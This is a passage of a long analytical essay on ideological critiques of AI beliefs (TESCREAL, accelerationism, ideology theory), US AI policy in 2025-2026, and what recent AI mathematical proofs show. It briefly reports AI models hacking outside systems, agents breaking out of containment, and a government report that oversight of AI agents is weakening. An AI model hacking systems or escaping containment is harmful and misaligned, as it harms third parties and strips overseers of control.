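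Technological optimism is also much older than any of them. During the French Revolution, the Marquis de Condorcet predicted that science would bring abundance and lengthen human life with no limit that we could specify. In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay asked why anyone who saw nothing but improvement in the past should expect nothing but decline in the future. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher in a century. The economist Julian Simon, another of Andreessen's saints, argued in 1981 that human ingenuity would overcome shortages of natural resources. A reader who wants to be optimistic without Land can look to thinkers such as Condorcet, a democrat who opposed slavery.

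Andreessen may depend on Land for the more specific claim that the machine of technology and capital has its own direction, which regulators can't change and shouldn't try to. A critic of that claim can usefully point to its origin, because Andreessen asserts it more than he argues for it, and Land drew much grimmer conclusions from the same picture.

### Everyone has a lineage

*The Great Idolatry*, an essay by a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, traces an intellectual ancestry for the critics of TESCREAL in turn. It introduces "R9PRESENTATIONALism", an acronym for more than twenty qualities, from "relational" to "localist", nine of which begin with P. One reader asked whether it was satire. The history is meant seriously, though the writer admits to not being an expert and calls the summary hugely oversimplified.

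On this account, the arguments began in the Reformation, when Jesuits, and later royalist Anglicans, attacked Calvinists for believing in predestination and for wanting to remake society according to a text. They defended ritual, beauty and tradition as ways for limited human beings to approach God. After the French Revolution, conservatives such as Edmund Burke turned these arguments against the Enlightenment. Romantic artists used them against industry and the market, and existentialists such as Martin Heidegger gave them a philosophical form, in which accepting death gives life its meaning. In the 1960s, activists brought all these arguments to the left. When Gebru and Torres attack people who hope to abolish death and suffering through technology, they are supposedly repeating what Catholics once said about Puritans.

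The essay also argues that calling TESCREAL a religion "seems to prove too much". Many of those who make this charge respect religion in other contexts, and some are religious themselves, so they need to explain what is wrong with this one. Torres would presumably answer that some religions have led to violence and that this one might too, but that is an objection to the violence rather than to TESCREAL being a religion.

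R9PRESENTATIONALism is a much weaker lineage than the one it answers. Gebru and Torres can show that Huxley led a eugenics society and that Bostrom posted to the Extropian list. *The Great Idolatry* offers no evidence that Gebru or Torres learned anything from Jesuits, and mostly relies on resemblance. The royalism, the part a modern reader would object to, has disappeared. The critics' conclusions also don't depend on this lineage. Gebru's argument that nobody can test a machine with no defined purpose is about engineering, and someone who rejects Jesuit theology could accept it.

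The author finds a real gap in the TESCREAL history, which leaves out Francis Bacon and William Godwin, who both wrote well before Galton. Bacon wanted science to extend human power over nature, including over how long we live, and in 1793 Godwin speculated that people might one day become immortal. Brennan proposes another ancestry, connecting the hope of improving this world to the secular humanism of the 1933 Humanist Manifesto. This ancestry sounds more respectable, but Huxley was also a prominent humanist and became the first president of the British Humanist Association in the 1960s.

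Eugenics in particular turns up almost everywhere. *The Great Idolatry* notes that the Black sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois supported a version of it. Galton introduced correlation into statistics while studying heredity, so a researcher who finds that racism correlates with poor health is using a eugenicist's tool. The theorem that e/acc takes from R. A. Fisher comes from his 1930 book, whose last third is about eugenics. A critic could therefore link e/acc to eugenics in one step, whereas linking Bengio to it takes more.

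Some arithmetic shows why this keeps happening. Suppose that every thinker learned from five earlier ones, and that one thinker in a hundred held vile views. The chance of finding at least one vile thinker among the five is

1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 5%.

Two steps back there are 25 thinkers, and the chance that at least one is dreadful is about 22%. Four steps back there are 625, and the chance is 99.8%. These numbers are invented and real influences overlap, but a patient enough historian will find somebody dreadful behind almost any belief. Finding such a person is about as likely whether the belief is sound or baseless, so, like the bribed engineer's report, it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the belief is true. A dreadful thinker one step back is more informative, particularly when the believer cites him with approval.

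In *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking*, Queloz and Cueni (2019) argue that Friedrich Nietzsche saw a similar difficulty. On his own premises, they say, any truthful history of our values would uncover origins that most of his contemporaries found objectionable, so if such origins were enough to discredit a value, we would have none left. Their reading differs from the usual one, in which Nietzsche discredits Christian morality by tracing it to resentment.

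### Turning the question on oneself

In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim observed that Marxists had explained bourgeois thought by the social position of the bourgeoisie, and that nothing stopped their opponents from doing the same to Marxism. He distinguished a "special" theory of ideology, which people apply only to their adversaries, from a "general" one, which they also apply to themselves. He argued that adopting the general theory turns the study of ideology from a weapon into a method of research, which he called the sociology of knowledge.

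Most critics of AI beliefs still use the special theory. Andreessen attributes other people's worries to *ressentiment* but gives economic arguments for his own hopes. Gebru attributes Bengio's alarm to the people he had been talking to, while Torres lists the weakness of longtermist arguments among the reasons for leaving longtermism. Yet Torres had also been reading new people, and Bengio had also been considering arguments. Different observers could describe either change of mind as an awakening or as social influence.

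David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, turned Mannheim's idea into a rule. His "symmetry principle", from *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), requires a sociologist to explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Historians had tended to explain Galileo's beliefs by the evidence and his opponents' beliefs by their prejudices. Bloor wanted them to look for evidence, training, interests and institutions on both sides. He thought Mannheim had lost his nerve by exempting mathematics and most of natural science from his theory, and he applied his own principle to every field, including sociology.

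An obvious objection is that this leads to relativism. If social position shapes all thought, it shapes Mannheim's too, and his theory seems to be only the outlook of a professor in Weimar Germany. And if the same kinds of causes explain true and false beliefs, it is hard to see how anyone could tell them apart. Mannheim answered that views from different positions can each be partial without being equally good, just as people who see a house from different sides can work out its shape by comparing what they see. He hoped that intellectuals, who come from many classes, would be especially good at this. This hope favored his own group, and it is the weakest part of his reply.

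Bloor accepted the word "relativism" in a limited sense. In 1982, he and his colleague Barry Barnes argued that all beliefs equally need an explanation of why people find them credible, but denied that this makes all beliefs equally true. Philosophers such as Paul Boghossian have objected that a belief's truth sometimes helps explain why people hold it. For example, people believe in dinosaurs partly because dinosaurs left bones.

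Both points can be right, as the example of a thermometer shows. The same physics explains the readings of a working thermometer and one stuck at 20 degrees, whether or not they are correct. When it is 20 degrees, both are correct, but only the working one would have shown something else if the temperature had been different. A sociologist can study AI beliefs in the same way, by looking at the causes on every side and asking which of them would have led to a different belief if the facts had been different. Hinton and Bengio became more worried after AI systems improved faster than they had expected, so their beliefs have changed at least once in response to AI itself. Andreessen was optimistic about technology in 2011, 2020 and 2023. That could be because it kept going well, so a better test would be what he wrote after something went badly.

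## Do these ideologies drive decisions, and whom do they serve?

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took it seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a man who thinks AGI will kill everyone, but he was involved at the time, and his post is some of the best evidence that TESCREAL ideas changed what people did.

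### Who started the race to AGI?

Gebru and Torres argue in their abstract that a framework rooted in eugenics "motivates much of" the goal of building AGI. Testing that claim requires asking whether people would have raced to build AGI without those ideas.

The founders' own accounts partly support the claim. Shane Legg has said that a book by Ray Kurzweil got him thinking seriously about AGI. He and Demis Hassabis approached Peter Thiel through a conference on the Singularity that Yudkowsky's institute organised, and won an early investment in DeepMind from him. Hassabis describes his motives differently. As a chess prodigy, he wondered how his mind came up with its moves, and he later designed video games and took a doctorate in neuroscience.

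In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A few months earlier he had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog. The email was private until later litigation made it public, so if he was trying to impress anyone, it was Musk. The email fits the pattern Gebru describes, in which people who fear AGI conclude that they should be the ones to build it. It also shows that Altman wanted to beat Google.

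The ambition to build machines with general intelligence is older than the TESCREAL bundle. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both came before transhumanism, which became an organised movement only in the late 1980s. By then most AI researchers had turned to narrower problems because the early promises had failed. So the ideology may explain why a few people returned to a goal that the rest of the field found embarrassing.

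Once AI products began to sell, the prospect of making money was enough to explain why companies pursued AI. ChatGPT gained around 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022. Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI, and Google rushed to release a rival. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta was also aiming for general intelligence, although its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, mocked fears of extinction.

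Chinese developers are a further test because most have no connection to the Extropians or to Oxford. In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that he wanted to build AGI mainly out of curiosity. He compared the expense to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play.

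These cases aren't fully independent, though. China's plan came a year after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, which made a great impression in China. Liang founded DeepSeek after ChatGPT had shown what was possible. The Chinese companies are good evidence that the race can continue without TESCREAL ideas, but weaker evidence that it would have started when it did without them.

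The ideas probably made the AI race start earlier and helped decide who would lead it. That influence is substantial, and effective altruists who hoped to make AI safer should find it uncomfortable. But discrediting the ideology now would not necessarily slow down companies that have hundreds of millions of customers.

A stricter test is whether the beliefs still drive decisions when they conflict with money. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, removed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board members had complained of a breakdown in trust, so this wasn't purely a contest between ideology and profit. Still, they had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out. In a more recent case, mentioned in *Trump's AI "constitution"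 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people in the company were concerned about AI risk, but their concern didn't determine what the executives did.

### Accelerationism in Washington

Critics also credit accelerationism with a great deal of influence over the US government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, written at the end of 2025, describes Trump as betting his presidency on a fast and lightly regulated expansion of AI. In his first week back in office, he signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. His administration released an action plan in July and launched the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, in November. It also partly shielded technology companies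 from tariffs and helped arrange deals for them in the Middle East.

Basu calls Trump "an AI accelerationist from the start". The label is fair if an accelerationist is anyone who wants more AI sooner, but it doesn't show that the ideas of Nick Land or Beff Jezos influenced his policy.

Trump's AI policy took much the same direction in his first term, before e/acc existed. In February 2019, three years before the movement emerged, he signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI that directed agencies to reduce barriers to its use. The following year, his administration issued guidance instructing them to avoid rules that would needlessly hamper innovation.

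In the second term, the administration went further, particularly in trying to stop states from regulating AI. Congress had twice refused to block state regulation by the time Axios was writing. Some of the people who might have brought accelerationist ideas into government came from venture capital. Sacks was an investor, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm. But people from venture capital also bring its financial interests, which are hard to separate from their ideas.

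Trump has plenty of other reasons to support AI, and they would be sufficient without any argument from thermodynamics. Axios describes an economy that was "treading water" outside the AI boom, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told Axios that Trump answers his texts at any hour. Basu adds the race with China, a rising stock market, and data centres that Trump can point to as monuments. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating technological primacy as a matter of national security lets the administration call any slowdown dangerous.

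Nationalism alone probably doesn't explain the administration's alliance with the AI companies. Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump strategist, is as nationalist as anyone in the movement, and he calls the alliance "crony capitalism". His disagreement with Trump suggests that access to Trump matters, since the executives have it and Bannon's working-class listeners don't. The administration's brief interest in reviewing models before release, after it saw what Mythos could do, also counts against accelerationism as the main cause, because Jezos's theory makes no exception for models that are good at hacking.

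The executive order of 29 September 2026 is a peculiar test case because it doesn't accelerate anything. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as "inaugurating the era of super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that agencies must use the new name in letters, reports and websites, but existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The legal definition stays the same for now, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has 60 days to draft another for Congress.

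Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order cites no other consultation. "Superintelligence" is also the title of Bostrom's book, but the shared word is not proof that Bostrom influenced Trump. Stanciuc suggests a simpler precedent in Trump's earlier renaming of a gulf and a lake.

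The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate one-page accord at the White House. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and leaves room for future laws. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, notes that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

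The preference for voluntary rules is close to industry AI optimism, but e/acc seems unlikely to have inspired outside audits. American governments have long trusted the technology industry to lead. Bill Clinton's 1997 framework for electronic commerce said the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Accelerationists probably made Trump's policy more combative, but there is less evidence that they changed its direction than that TESCREAL ideas contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI.

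### From benefit to belief

Even if ideology explains only some of these decisions, critics may still argue that it survives because it benefits someone. Gebru and Torres say the language of safety helps AI companies evade accountability. Others say Andreessen's optimism makes him richer. Both claims could be true without explaining why people hold these views.

Jon Elster set out what a functional explanation would need. Suppose a critic claims that warnings of extinction persist because they protect AI companies from scrutiny. On Elster's account the critic must show that

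1. the warnings reduce scrutiny of the companies;
2. the companies benefit from this;
3. the people who issue the warnings don't intend that effect;
4. the companies don't recognise where the benefit comes from;
5. the benefit keeps the warnings going, through a chain of causes that passes through the companies.

The third and fourth conditions distinguish a function from a plan. If a company's executives know that frightening people is good for business and do it for that reason, their intention explains the warnings, and a critic should look for evidence of that intention, such as internal emails. Most critics argue only for the first two conditions. Elster thought social scientists almost never established the fifth.

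He also objected to a way of rescuing such explanations. When a government acted against the short-term interests of capitalists, some Marxists said that it must be serving their long-term interests. A critic could argue the same way about AI, saying that Anthropic is protecting its profits when it opposes a regulation and protecting its profits ten years from now when it asks for one. Neither action is evidence for the critic's theory, because the theory fits both.

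The theory of ideology says that people in an unjust society have false beliefs because those beliefs preserve the society. In *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, a summary of his 1996 book, the philosopher Michael Rosen compares this with saying that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves. The giraffe explanation makes sense because individual giraffes with longer necks ate better and left more young. Rosen finds no counterpart to natural selection that would make societies produce the beliefs that preserve them, and no good evidence that they generally do.

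Rosen considers a reply that Marxists often make. Rulers naturally form ideas that suit them, and they control the means of spreading those ideas, so it's no surprise that such ideas dominate. This reply names a mechanism, so we can check whether the audience believes what it hears. The public mostly hasn't believed what it hears about AI. The companies and the president have money and publicity, yet Axios describes poll after poll showing deep concern about the technology.

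Other sociologists are more optimistic about functional explanation. Williams (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, quotes Arthur Stinchcombe's argument that many psychological and social processes can connect a benefit back to its cause, and that researchers can test these processes like any other causal claim. Elster could accept this if researchers specify the process.

One candidate is selection by investors. Suppose that 100 people want to start AI companies and 20 of them sincerely believe that AI will transform the world. Investors like conviction, so they fund half of the believers and a tenth of the others. This gives

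20 × 0.5 = 10 funded believers

80 × 0.1 = 8 funded doubters.

Believers were 20% of the applicants but are now 10 / 18 ≈ 56% of the funded founders. The benefit explains why optimism is common among founders, even though nobody lied or changed their mind. Grants for research on AI risk could select worried researchers in the same way. One could check whether either has happened by comparing the applicants who got the money with those who didn't.

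### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Elster's first condition, that the warnings have the alleged effect, is the easiest to test. Critics of AI risk concern often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps and finds several of them doubtful. One step is that talk of extinction causes hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which in turn caused more worry. Even if the talk did attract money, it wouldn't follow that the money drew attention away from present harms.

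Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

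People who read about existential risk rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. They didn't consistently care less about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing these harms, by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the experiment. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

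One contrary result came from the second experiment, where reading about existential risk lowered the rated *impact* of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Even if none were true, a 5% threshold would produce about 3.5 false positives, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After adjustment, the drop just missed the 5% threshold (P = 0.051).

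The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 Americans, didn't find the drop again. Its estimate was a *rise* of 0.11 points with P = 0.45, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.15. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15 = −0.18 to 0.40.

A fall of more than a fifth of a point would be hard to reconcile with this. The discrepancy could be due to chance, the British participants in the second experiment, or a change in how many statements each person rated. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about present harms, at least right after reading them.

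The experiments are much weaker evidence about legislators and editors. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk as serious, but legislators with limited time for hearings and editors with limited space have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

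A researcher could test for such distraction by counting hearings, front pages or grants before and after May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Totals would matter more than shares, because ethics research could shrink as a share of a growing field while producing more papers than ever. Silva and Oduro's finding that safety papers had overtaken ethics papers at leading conferences therefore doesn't show that ethics research declined. Congress wasn't wholly distracted. It passed the Take It Down Act, signed by Trump in May 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. By then it had passed no safety rules for the most powerful AI models.

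### Hype, capture or sabotage?

Critics disagree about whom AI risk concern helps. Some think it is advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful enough to end the world. Vance and Andreessen have suggested that big companies use it to get rules that crush small ones. Trump and Sacks describe it as an attack on the industry and a benefit to China. These three accounts predict different behaviour. Risk concern can't raise the value of AI companies and ruin them at once, though different people might be trying to do each.

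| Supposed function | Who would gain | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | AI companies in general | The warnings come mainly from sellers, increase when they need money and soften when they scare investors |
| Regulatory capture | The leading companies | The leaders ask for binding rules that fall hardest on small rivals, and resist rules aimed at themselves |
| Sabotage | China, or Trump's domestic opponents | The warnings come from people with no stake in the industry, who want limits on American companies alone |

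The events of 2026 allow a rough check on whether these ideologies drive decisions. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered 1,171 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities could grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control it. The statement came about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

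The headlines overstated what the employees wanted. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Signing a request for tools is easy, and the signatories were a self-selected fraction of the workforce, so we can't infer from the statement what most employees think.

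It still fits poorly with the sabotage theory, because many of the signatories own shares that a slowdown might make less valuable, and they asked for an international effort, which would presumably include China. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) treats their wealth as suspicious, remarking that what scares them is about to make them "very, very rich". It estimates that stock market listings could release well over $100 billion in shares pledged to philanthropy, much of it for causes that effective altruists favour. But if a movement is about to receive a fortune in AI shares, it has a strong reason not to wreck the companies that issued them.

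Their position looks less hypocritical if each company faces a dilemma. The numbers below represent how good the outcome is for your company, counting both money and safety.

| | The other company races | The other company slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **You race** | 2 | 4 |
| **You slow down** | 1 | 3 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 from slowing down together. Someone in this position can sincerely ask for a joint slowdown while continuing to race. The statement includes this argument, citing "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country.

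The same table also describes a cartel, because companies that are spending enormous sums to outdo each other would save money by agreeing to spend less. The table doesn't show whether the 3 stands for safety or for profit. It would help to know whether the companies accept outside inspection, and whether they support limits that bind them more tightly than their smaller rivals.

AI companies' record on regulation is mixed. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly every start-up. It should therefore have been useless to a company hoping to burden small rivals, though a company worried about catastrophe might have welcomed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic criticised the first draft but said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These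 responses are more consistent with a dislike of being regulated than with a plan to capture the regulators.

In July 2026 OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", while Meta declined to comment. Hassabis had proposed an international standards body to set protocols for new models, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it. A capture theorist can fairly point out that the leading companies might end up writing the standards. September's accord fits that theory less well because it puts no legal burden on competitors. It looks more like an attempt to avoid law than to exploit it, although some signatories may have wanted more, and Amodei called it only "a start".

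Amodei's case is also the best test of the hype theory. In his September essay he wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improving AI models. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) describes the essay as a call for restraint across all the leading companies. Mitchell's *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (2026) quotes Trump's response that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Curi and Caputo report that such attacks were worrying for investors, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. If Amodei's warnings were only advertising, he would have had good reason to tone them down.

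He didn't, and *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his positions have been consistent for years. That counts against hype, which should vary with the need for money. But the warnings hadn't obviously hurt him either, so we can't learn much from them about his sincerity. Berkowitz puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at more than $100 billion, over ten times the level a year earlier, and Trump invited him to dinner three days after news of the hostile memo broke.

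Basu reports that the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The warning is weaker evidence of the company's beliefs than it seems, because companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks and investors can sue over omissions. A lawyer who thought extinction very unlikely might include it anyway. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could be a real sacrifice, but OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would make waiting easier.

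Stock prices could provide a more direct test of whether AI warnings are hype or sabotage. After a prominent warning, AI shares should outperform the rest of the market if warnings are good advertising, and underperform if they damage the industry. Amodei's essay offered the most obvious opportunity for this test, but Trump confounded it by calling the whole thing a hoax on the first trading day after the essay.

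None of the three accounts explains the whole pattern. The sabotage account fits worst, because so many of the people warning about AI work in the industry. The hype and capture accounts may describe some executives some of the time. For the employees, the simplest explanation so far is that they are worried and don't want to be the only ones who stop.

### Optimists with something to gain

The function of industry AI optimism is easier to see because its holders don't hide it. Curi and Caputo report that Huang and Nadella are trying to win over the public with a more positive message. Both run companies that profit when others build more AI. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly every competitor in the AI race, so a joint slowdown would be particularly bad for it. Huang has also argued in Washington that restricting chip sales to China hasn't slowed Chinese AI. Lifting those restrictions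 would let Nvidia sell more chips.

None of this shows that Huang is insincere. To show that, a critic would need evidence that he privately doubts what he tells the public, or acts as if he does. Investors who put their own fortunes into AI companies presumably expect those companies to grow. Their investments are weaker evidence that they expect AI to be good for humanity, since a harmful product can also be profitable.

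Bias is more plausible, and psychologists have demonstrated a mechanism for it. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the documents from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each predicted what a judge would award, up to $100,000. Students who learned their role before reading the documents disagreed by about $18,500 on average, with the plaintiffs expecting more. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000. Having a stake in the case seems to have changed how students read the evidence, even though they earned a bonus for accuracy.

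Most founders read about AI's dangers and benefits after staking their careers on it, and may sincerely judge the evidence to be more favorable than it is. People who take jobs in AI safety also do much of their reading after choosing their role. The experiment is a reason to expect some bias on both sides, but it doesn't show how much, and a biased prediction can still come true.

People who speak against their own interests therefore deserve more weight. An Anthropic engineer with valuable shares who wants to be able to slow AI development is more credible about its dangers than a campaigner whose salary depends on warning about them. Similarly, an economist with no AI investments who expects large benefits is more credible than Andreessen. The Pew survey suggests that optimists without a financial stake exist, since many of the mostly hopeful experts it surveyed work at universities.

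The optimists also have something like the mill owner's loop. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a political fund called Leading the Future, which began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. If those candidates win and light rules raise profits, the backers will have more money to spend on the next election. This could keep regulation light even if the spending persuades nobody that AI is good for them.

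It is harder to know whether profit also sustains the founders' own optimism, but some of them will sell their shares and retire. If they are just as hopeful ten years later, with nothing left to gain, the money probably wasn't what kept them believing.

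## Are the criticised beliefs false?

It makes sense to ask why people believe something once somebody has shown that it is false. Many critics of beliefs about AI start by explaining why people hold them. The writer C. S. Lewis complained about this habit in 1941 and invented a boy named Ezekiel Bulver to illustrate it. Ezekiel's father argues that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man."

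Andreessen blames other people's "mistaken values" on resentment, but he only assumes that the values are mistaken. Torres calls the hopes and fears around superintelligence a secular religion, which will sound like a refutation only to readers who already think superintelligence isn't coming. Trump's posts about a hoax gave no reason to think that AI is safe.

The critics rely on three factual premises. The first is that general AI is a fantasy or hype. Becker, for instance, finds superintelligence scientifically implausible. The second, from Trump, is that catastrophe is a hoax. The third is that promised abundance is a cover story that lets rich men avoid regulation or ignore present problems. Each premise needs its own evidence, because discrediting the believers doesn't show whether their beliefs are false, just as proving that a dam engineer was bribed doesn't show whether the dam is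 safe.

### What the proofs show

In 2021 Gebru co-wrote a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together pieces of text by probability without reference to meaning. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the phrase sarcastically that day in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

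Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. In its simplest form, it is the claim that you can estimate how many primes there are up to a number n, with an error of little more than √n, by treating each whole number x above 1 as if it were prime with probability 1/ln x. For n = 1,000,000, the method predicts about 78,627 primes. There are 78,498, so the error is 129, well below √n = 1,000. Computers could check any number of such cases without proving the hypothesis, because it covers every n.

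Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann Hypothesis, since a valid proof of a different statement wouldn't prove it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked it. Aaronson had pointed out that bugs in Lean once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Two of the checkers address this worry because their makers have proved, assuming standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

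On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a table of four numbers a, b, c and d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table each has more than two quintillion terms. A computer can find the determinant without writing them all out, in roughly n<sup>3</sup> steps for an n × n table, because the minus signs allow shortcuts. The conjecture says that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

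e<sup>c(log n)<sup>4/3</sup></sup>

for some positive constant c. Any power of n, say n<sup>k</sup>, equals e<sup>k log n</sup>, and c(log n)<sup>4/3</sup> eventually overtakes k log n however large k is. So no fixed power of n is enough.

One can still maintain that the models are parrots that understand nothing. But if they can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, their lack of understanding is not much of a limitation.

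Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, accepts the result but denies that it means AGI has arrived. He points out that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months. He also argues that mathematics is a special case, because Lean can verify an answer and nothing comparable exists for medicine or business. He compares the result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which relied on methods that turned out to be useful for little else.

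The point about human guidance already looks weaker. In the week of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points, a problem open for decades. Aaronson reports that they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

Marcus's point about verification is stronger, and Yudkowsky partly agrees with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky thinks that includes making better AI, so he compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Marcus has in mind the work that has no such test. They disagree about how much of the world's work, and of AI research in particular,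 can be checked quickly and reliably. AI research is somewhere in the middle. Researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's score, but each trial may use a great deal of computing power, and a better score doesn't always mean a better model.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, very little of which consists of proving theorems, so the proofs don't show that AGI in that sense exists. But it was wrong to dismiss talk of machines rivalling the best human minds as hype, at least in mathematics, one of the fields where people most respect intelligence.

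In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that before any AI takeover we would see agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics, and that this would be the time to panic. He is impatient with people who now propose to wait for some other sign. Anyone who called these things impossible should admit the mistake. But the strength of a warning sign depends on the reasoning that connects it to the danger, and a machine could be superb at mathematics without being disposed to harm anyone.

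### From capability to catastrophe

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI risk is a hoax, since the institute is a government body that tests the models. But it doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, because the danger from weaker oversight depends on whether the agents are inclined to misbehave.

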